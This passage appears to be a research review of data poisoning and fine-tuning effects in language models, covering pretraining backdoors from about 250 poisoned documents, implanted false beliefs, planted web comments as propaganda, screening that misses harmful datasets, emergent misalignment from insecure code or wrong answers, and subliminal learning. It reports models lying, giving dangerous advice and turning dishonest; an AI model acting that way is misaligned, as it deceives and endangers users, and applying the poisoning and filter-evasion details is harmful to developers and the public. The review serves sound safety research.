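Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens to implant one claim. That would be just over one token in a million in a pretraining corpus as large as the one for the largest K2-Horizon model, but in their experiment, documents containing the claim made up half of the training documents. These documents repeated the claim clearly and consistently, and this training came last, so no later text could correct it. By contrast, a stray error on the web is usually a passing remark on a page about something else, and other pages often contradict it.

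Such concentrated training leaves unusual traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, 20 of them on false claims. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false baking advice, they could translate the difference into words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about cakes. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of this bias, but sometimes models then learned the intended material less well. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to how models change in broader training.

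Sutradhar and Roger found another side effect of training on false claims when they asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8 per cent chance of being real, on average, while models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim gave them 34 per cent. Confident writing about one nonexistent thing apparently made the models more likely to accept others. A few wrong pages in a huge corpus would probably have a weaker effect.

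We therefore can't use the thresholds from these experiments to estimate how many false web pages it takes to mislead a model. A better test would add the false documents during pretraining, at a realistic density and alongside true ones, and then continue with the usual later stages. A researcher who commented on Højmark and Scheurer's article reported a step in that direction, in which the researcher's team implanted claims in Nemotron 3 120B before its final fine-tuning. The team found that the model acted on the claims without losing any of its general abilities. If this result holds more widely, the odd side effects may come partly from training on the false documents so late, and false beliefs acquired earlier could be harder to notice.

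Some real data does resemble the experiments. When a company updates a finished model on a small collection of recent documents, one claim may make up a large share of the new text. The documents will also agree with one another if they come from a coordinated campaign, or from a language model that made the same mistake in all of them. Churina's results suggest that the truth needs to be well represented in the same update, because the model's earlier knowledge may not protect it from the false claim.

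## Why a few poisoned documents can be enough

In the experiments with synthetic documents, models usually adopted a false claim only after training on thousands of documents. But a few hundred may be enough to create a backdoor, even in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly changed as models grew. Researchers had mostly measured such attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. If an attack needed a fixed share, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on the most text and an attacker would have to plant more documents.

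### The same 250 documents at every size

The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining.

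In the test, each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. The backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor did not work.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smaller model would need about 5,400 for the largest.

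Larger models might need fewer examples to learn something, which could hide any dilution from the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, with the same number of poisoned documents. The backdoor worked about equally well, so the amount of clean text made little difference by itself, at least over a fourfold range.

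The result also held for a different behaviour. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and how reliably the trigger worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a chat model comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

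Whether poisoning succeeds depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on how they are spread across training batches. When many fell in the same batch, it took more of them to poison the model. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples, and a batch provides only one step, however many it contains.

Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour.

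### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

Souly and colleagues don't offer a full explanation, but the next-token loss provides a possible one. A model learns what to predict after a particular piece of text, so the documents that most affect its prediction are those containing similar text.

If 250 pages give the wrong opening year for a famous bridge and 10,000 give the right one, a model that fits the corpus perfectly assigns the wrong year a probability of 2.4 per cent. If the corpus then grows twentyfold but still has only 250 wrong pages, the probability falls to 0.12 per cent.

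Now suppose the 250 pages instead put gibberish after a phrase that nobody else uses. Gibberish follows the phrase in all 250 cases, and this stays true when the corpus grows twentyfold, because none of the new pages contain the phrase.

The share of bad data can therefore be a reasonable measure if it is calculated only from text on the same subject. For a false claim about a bridge, that means the pages about the bridge. For a backdoor, it means the pages that contain the trigger, all of which are poisoned. Dividing by the whole corpus makes an attack look harmless even if nothing else in the corpus contradicts it.

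This doesn't explain why the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. A model also needs enough examples of a pattern to learn it, as it does with ordinary facts, and a more complicated behaviour might need more.

Clean text can also weaken a backdoor without contradicting it, because every training step changes parameters that the backdoor relies on. Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. They had too few cases to say which way of mixing makes a backdoor last longest.

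### Poison aimed at beliefs

If this explanation is right, an attacker should find it harder to change what a model says about a subject that many accurate pages cover. Vaccines are a good test. In a January 2025 Nature Medicine study of medical misinformation, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, Alber, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led the model to produce 4.8 per cent more harmful content.

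That is worrying for such a small share of the data, particularly in medicine. But the effect is much weaker than the one Souly and colleagues got with an eighth as many documents, which made models write gibberish whenever they saw a trigger. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if accurate pages about vaccines competed with the false ones.

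A model's answers should be easier to influence when a question has no settled answer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which these passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the planted side than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data favoured the planted side 52 to 55 per cent of the time, which is close to no preference.

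Graf and colleagues report their results by the poisoned share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can also estimate how many of those tokens were poisoned. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about eleven times as much text as the smallest one, so at a poisoned share of 0.001 per cent it trained on about as many poisoned tokens as the smallest model did at 0.01 per cent.

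| Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference, 65 million parameters | Rise in preference, 709 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| About 26,000 | 3.0 points | not tested |
| About 270,000 | 9.5 points | 11.1 points |
| About 2.7 million | 18.6 points | 17.6 points |
| About 28 million | not tested | 20.7 points |

The two models responded similarly to the same amount of poison, although it was ten times more diluted in the larger one's training data. The other three sizes fit the same pattern fairly well. The near-constant number of poisoned documents may therefore apply to an ordinary opinion as well as to backdoors, if little in the rest of the corpus contradicts that opinion.

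The effect also levelled off. For the 709-million-parameter model, a hundred times as much poison didn't even double the rise in preference.

Models can also learn false claims about settled facts if enough of their training data is poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned. One set of poisoned documents contained conversations about 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and the factual answers were always wrong. Afterwards, the models shifted towards the planted answers, even when the researchers reworded the questions about the same pairs. One model said that California is larger than Texas and gave invented areas for both.

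If the poison was split equally among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens, more than twice as many as Souly's 250 documents combined. Zhang and colleagues didn't try smaller amounts for beliefs, so their study doesn't show how few tokens would have been enough.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by planting equal numbers of documents about a rare trigger, an open question and a well-known fact in the same corpus. None of these studies did that. If the explanation is right, adding clean text should weaken only the false claim about the well-known fact.

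### What survives later training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning lasts through the later stages of training by fine-tuning their poisoned models on helpful and harmless answers, then training them on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect afterward.

Three of the four attacks tested persisted. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat the contents of its prompt, and the third was the biased comparisons. The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger. On prompts without it, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would probably not notice anything wrong.

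Zhang and colleagues tested only the gibberish backdoor at lower shares. It clearly persisted at 0.001 per cent of the data, or about a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. This agrees quite well with Souly's results, where about 420,000 tokens were enough and about 170,000 were not.

The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. After the later training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but the backdoor had not disappeared. When the trigger appeared, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of refusing or helping. This is consistent with the idea that later training provides no evidence against a trigger, since the safety examples didn't contain it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated behaviour, in which the answer has to be both harmful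 and relevant to the request.

Opinions faded much more in Graf's experiments. After fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, the models kept only part of the preference they had learned in pretraining, and larger models generally kept less.

| Parameters | Rise in preference after pretraining | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
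| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

These figures are for models trained on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned. Each pair of rivals had only 20 test questions, so a change of one to three points may be due to chance.

It is unclear why the biased comparisons persisted for Zhang and colleagues but almost vanished in Graf's larger models. The two groups used similar poisoned documents in the same proportion, but different fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning examples that teach a model to give balanced answers could weaken a preference for one car maker over another, even if the examples don't mention cars. The results may also be closer than they sound, because a measurable effect can be small.

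Backdoors don't seem to fade with size in the same way. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data could survive later training on clean data, and that it was stronger in larger models, up to the four billion parameters they tested. We might expect this difference if later training changes how a model usually answers but includes no examples of how to respond to the trigger.

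### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The experiments so far suggest that diluting poisoned data with clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. It can also make the backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named this effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it more powerful.

In the main experiment, researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies made up entirely of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. Such lists can still pass a habit from one model to another if both started out as the same model, an effect known as subliminal learning.

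A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users with no instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or gave no name.

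The longer training on the larger dataset doesn't explain this. A copy trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps gave no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7 per cent with 30 per cent of the data poisoned. It was zero when the data was entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

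Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier that could already recognise handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the classifier call it a 7. This happened 9.8 per cent of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 per cent.

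The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images. The clean images changed how widely the classifier responded to it. The kind of clean image also mattered, since the rate fell to 6.2 per cent when 9,000 more images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 were added instead.

### A regression that explains the effect

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the request for numbers always appear together, so a model trained only on those lists has no evidence of which one should trigger an answer in German. It tends to link German to the request, which is a much larger part of the prompt than the name. It therefore answers in English when a question doesn't ask for numbers. The clean lists contain the same kind of request without the German answers, so when a model is trained on both, only the name can account for the switch to German.

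Clarke and colleagues express this with a regression, a formula that divides the credit for an outcome among its possible causes. The strength of the habit on an ordinary prompt that contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L ranges from 0 (no habit) to 1 (the full habit of the model that wrote the poisoned lists). n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constant a describes how hard it is to link the habit to the task during training, and c describes how hard it is to link the habit to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, which makes the habit much harder to link to the trigger than to the task.

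With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/50) = 1 / 31.3 ≈ 0.03

so the habit hardly appears. Adding 1,000 clean examples of the same task changes the last term from 30 to 1,500/1,050, or about 1.43, and L rises to 0.37.

| Clean examples added | L, if the task is the same (q = 1) | L, if the task is unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
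| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

More clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here. With only 100 poisoned examples, the limit would be 0.06. So the formula also implies that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

The experiments support both predictions. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model gave no German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, it began to learn the habit at about 500 poisoned examples. Removing the names from all the prompts also removed the effect.

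But the formula doesn't explain every result. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, although the formula keeps L near zero in that case. The effect also doesn't occur with every kind of poison. Examples of risky financial advice made a model misbehave without clean data, and adding clean data mostly confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger.

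It is uncertain how much this matters for pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues didn't test. In their experiments, adding clean data eventually weakened the habit again, once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Souly's 250 documents would be spread far more thinly than that across a large model's training data. An ordinary corpus already contains plenty of text that resembles the start of a poisoned document but lacks the trigger, so more clean text may add no further contrast.

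The effect is easier to imagine in fine-tuning, where developers often combine small datasets from several sources. If the examples from one source show an unwanted habit and share a recognisable format, examples from the other sources could supply the contrast. A developer who trained a test model on the suspicious dataset alone might then wrongly conclude that the dataset was safe.

### Propaganda for chatbots

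Propagandists would usually want a model to repeat a claim to everyone, not only to people who type a trigger. They don't need access to a developer's data if they can post on pages the developer will later collect. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections as one possible way to do this. They inserted comments into stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and processed the copies as a developer would.

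They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9 per cent were still there after software had extracted the text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

so if somebody commented on every page that seemed to allow it, about 0.13 per cent of all the pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters they used. The true figure for comments is probably lower, because many sites block automated posts in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. Other companies' filters may also be stricter or looser.

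Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, such as gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived in a recognisable form. A false claim in ordinary prose is hard to separate from the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text.

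Planted passages can get into the training data and still have little effect on the finished model. In the same study, fine-tuning removed most of the preference that the passages had created in the larger models. A campaign about a well-known event would also have to compete with all the accurate reports of it.

A chatbot that repeats a campaign's claim may not have learned it in training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can find a planted page within hours of its publication. They are most likely to repeat the page's claim when reputable sources haven't covered the subject, since the search may find nothing else. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, most models relied on an untrustworthy document almost every time it was the only relevant one in the prompt. A false answer caused by such a gap in coverage could disappear as soon as somebody publishes an accurate account.

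If a hundred planted pages contain the claim that a small-town mayor took a bribe, and a chatbot repeats it, researchers could first ask again with the search tool switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from the search. If it remains, they could put the same question to an earlier model whose training data ended before the pages appeared. If the earlier model also makes the claim, its answer must be a guess or come from another source. If only the newer model makes it, the planted pages are a plausible cause, although the two models will differ in other ways too. Repeating the comparison with a rumour about a famous politician, whom thousands of other pages describe, would help show how much the effect depends on the lack of other coverage.

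## How wrong answers can change a model's wider conduct

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers can change how it behaves on subjects that the answers never mention, even when nobody has planted a trigger. By contrast, a false page about a bridge normally affects only what a model says about that bridge.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model on bad answers in one area can change its conduct in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Consciousness with the Serial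 Numbers Filed Off* (2026), misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero to about 20 per cent.

In the usual test for emergent misalignment, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled answers.

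Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause. They suggested that the teaching examples did no harm because an assistant could give those answers without bad intentions. However, the second dataset does seem to cause misalignment in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent when they presented the questions as preparation for a class.

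The bad examples needn't involve code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much, so the effect isn't just a loss of that training.

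Different datasets lead to different misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares thirteen datasets and eight open models and finds that models with the same score on the standard questions can misbehave in different ways.

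### A change of character

Wang and colleagues explain these results as a change in the kind of character the model presents. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speaker, including villains and con artists. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, and responding more like a villain is one such change. Villains also do other bad things, and nothing in the training examples discourages the model from doing those too.

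To look for such characters, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It is often possible to work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then tested the likeliest ones by steering, which means adding a feature's direction d to the activations h with a chosen strength α:

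h′ = h + α·d

The most effective feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other leading features concerned sarcasm. The evidence was more direct when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, because its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

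Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant could cause misalignment, and those that had risen most during fine-tuning were not the most effective. Steering therefore shows that a feature can produce bad conduct, but not that fine-tuning produces it in the same way.

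Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning prompts in the activations of the original model:

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h is the activation for the test prompt and c is the average activation for the training prompts. Fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no difference when a model was simply instructed to be evil.

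Format also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Across their tests, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The models also did not all change in the same direction internally. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice caused similar changes (cosine 0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code caused unrelated changes (cosine −0.04).

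These findings are compatible with a character that appears mainly in situations resembling the training examples, but they count against a single evil character that takes over in every situation. Dubiński and colleagues propose something closer to the first account.

### Harmless answers that the model knows are wrong

Bad medical advice is both false and dangerous, so training a model on it can't show which property changes the model's conduct. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on false answers that could hardly hurt anyone, on school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

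The model wrote its own wrong answers, following an instruction that the researchers removed before training. It then rewrote each answer three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated all the answers for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five grades. In an example from a smaller model, the mildest answer about where to see the Eiffel Tower was Madrid, a middling one was London, and the worst put the tower afloat in the Gulf of Mexico. (Madrid and London seem equally wrong, so the grades are rough.)

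In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to Betley's questions was about 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors and more than 60 per cent after training on the worst. The model lost little general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell. The correlations were above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute, but each rests on very few models because there were only five grades of error. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

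After training, the measures of the model's beliefs gave different results. The answers it wrote to new questions were about as wrong as its training data, but when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this "internal inconsistency" and propose that it causes the misalignment.

### One false fact at a time

Developers rarely train models on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update individual facts. The researchers therefore chose 12 facts the model already believed and trained a separate model on a false version of each. One set of answers, for instance, assumed that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. The 120 questions for each fact included practical ones, such as a Londoner's request for help planning a weekend in Paris.

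They had a model write each false dataset in two versions. In the "instructed" version, they told this model to answer incorrectly about the subject and never admit it. In the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model saw only questions and answers.

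A truthfulness probe then measured how much of the original belief had survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A large value means that the model still represents the true fact as true. A value below zero means that the false version has replaced it.

All the models stated the false fact when asked. But among those trained on the instructed answers, models that still represented the truth more strongly tended to be more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the AI Security Institute's. The 0.96 excludes the fact about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its remaining belief in the truth would predict.

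The immersive version caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on the institute's questions, but the immersive one caused less misalignment on Betley's. The difference was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some political news.

On the character account, belief might matter because a model that asserts a claim it represents as false is acting like a liar, and liars misbehave in other ways. A model that believes a false history of Britain can repeat it and still be answering honestly. The traits that grew most in the models trained on the four subjects were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, which fits this account.

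### What the correlation leaves unproved

The facts that best survived training may be the most absurd to deny. If so, the absurdity of the wrong answers could cause both the model's continued belief in those facts and its misalignment, without either causing the other.

The comparison between instructed and immersive answers is better evidence, because the fact is the same in both. But misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models even when they still believed the truth as much as the instructed models did, so something about the answers other than their effect on belief must also matter.

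The probe results are also hard to reconcile. In the single-fact experiment, misalignment was highest where the probe still separated truth from falsehood. In the experiment with five grades, the worst answers caused the most misalignment, but the probe was less able to tell them from the truth after the model was trained on them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues count both results as inconsistency because two measures disagree in each case, but counting disagreement in either direction makes a theory easier to confirm.

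Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, even though obviously wrong advice should contradict a model's beliefs more. Part of this difference may come from their scoring, which treated absurd answers as incoherent.

A stronger test would change the belief and keep the fine-tuning data identical. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that make it firmly believe the false claim, then fine-tune both that copy and an unmodified copy on the same instructed answers. If inconsistency is the cause, the copy that believes the claim should stay better behaved.

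### Why screening missed the difference

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked whether a developer could have spotted the more harmful datasets before training. They ran the data for seven of the facts through Llama Guard, a program that flags unsafe text, and also had GPT-4o judge it for harm.

| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, either version | at most 2.25% | at most 1.25% |
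| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

The filters detected openly harmful advice, though Llama Guard's results also depended on the subject. A pleasant answer about a weekend in Paris contained nothing for them to detect.

A simple classifier that counted words could tell the instructed and immersive answers apart 89.3 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent, not far above chance, because it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

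They also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty or evil. Both false versions scored higher than true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so this method detected that the data was false, but it did not show which version would do more damage. Only the sycophancy score distinguished the two false versions on all seven facts, and the researchers suspect this reflects the instruction to assert the claim and never qualify it.

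The misbehaviour was broad enough for ordinary tests to catch after training. For updates to a model's knowledge, the researchers recommend checking whether the model believes the new fact, not only whether it repeats the fact.

### How much of the data has to be wrong

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, of which between 10 and 90 per cent were wrong. They then tested each model on its own subject and on the general questions about conduct. These are their results for obviously wrong answers about finance and law, with the dangerous answers counted out of about 100 questions:

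| Wrong answers in the training data | Dangerous answers on finance | Dangerous answers on law | "Evil" conduct after finance training | "Evil" conduct after legal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 51 | 37 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 72 | 87 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

As errors increase, a model's performance on the subject worsens before its wider conduct does, and neither worsens in proportion to the errors. When 90 per cent of the training data contained subtle errors, the rate of evil conduct was 38.9 per cent for finance and 46.5 per cent for law, but models trained on bad code never showed any.

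Ouyang and colleagues conclude that making even 10 per cent of the data wrong causes a dramatic drop in quality and safety, but their tables don't support this for safety. Excellent answers on finance did fall from 89 to 16 with 10 per cent wrong data. However, they compared the model with the original GPT-4o rather than one fine-tuned entirely on correct answers, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop. Some of the "evil" conduct also looks more like bad advice on a new subject than malice, as when a model trained on finance recommended pouring water on burning oil.

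Other experiments found different thresholds. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice in the training data was wrong, but with insecure code, misalignment appeared only at 75 per cent. The toxic persona feature was already more active with 5 per cent incorrect data, when the model still passed every behavioural test.

Wrong answers affect honesty at the lowest shares of the training data, so a model may start to misstate facts at a much lower share than it takes to make it recommend crimes. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes mixing bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data, and *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* reports that 1 per cent was enough to reduce honest behaviour by more than 20 per cent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports substantial dishonesty at 1 to 5 per cent.

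The threshold also depends on how closely the test resembles the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. When asked to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with only 20 per cent insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

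An invented calculation shows how a threshold could arise if fine-tuning shifts a model between two characters. On easy questions, suppose an honest assistant is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 90 per cent. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds of the dishonest character by 0.9/0.01, or 90, and each right answer divides them by 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. Over many examples, the dishonest character wins if the share of wrong answers exceeds

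ln 9.9 / (ln 90 + ln 9.9) ≈ 0.34

If the questions are hard enough that the honest assistant gets 30 per cent of them wrong, the threshold rises to about 0.64. Errors on hard questions are weaker evidence of dishonesty because an honest assistant makes them too.

Real models change more gradually than this, and training can produce more than two characters. For example, a model could become an assistant that is dishonest about code and honest about everything else. When the bad examples have a recognisable form, a character that is dishonest only in response to that form fits the data best, which would explain why the misalignment in Dubiński's models appeared only with the right cue.

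### Traits that pass through numbers

Training data can also change a model's conduct without containing any errors. In one case, a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. This effect is called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on number lists the teacher had generated. The student then also preferred owls.

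*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction:

v = average of [h(with the owl instruction) − h(with a neutral instruction)]

This shift makes "owl" a more likely answer to a question about animals. It also slightly changes which digits the teacher writes, in a way specific to that model. The student can imitate those digits by learning the same shift, which also makes it prefer owls. A different model represents owls in a different direction, so training it on the same digits doesn't give it that preference.

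Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which almost eliminated the effect. Reversing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of the effect. They could also predict which traits would pass on. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make the model favour those animals, and none of these preferences passed to the student.

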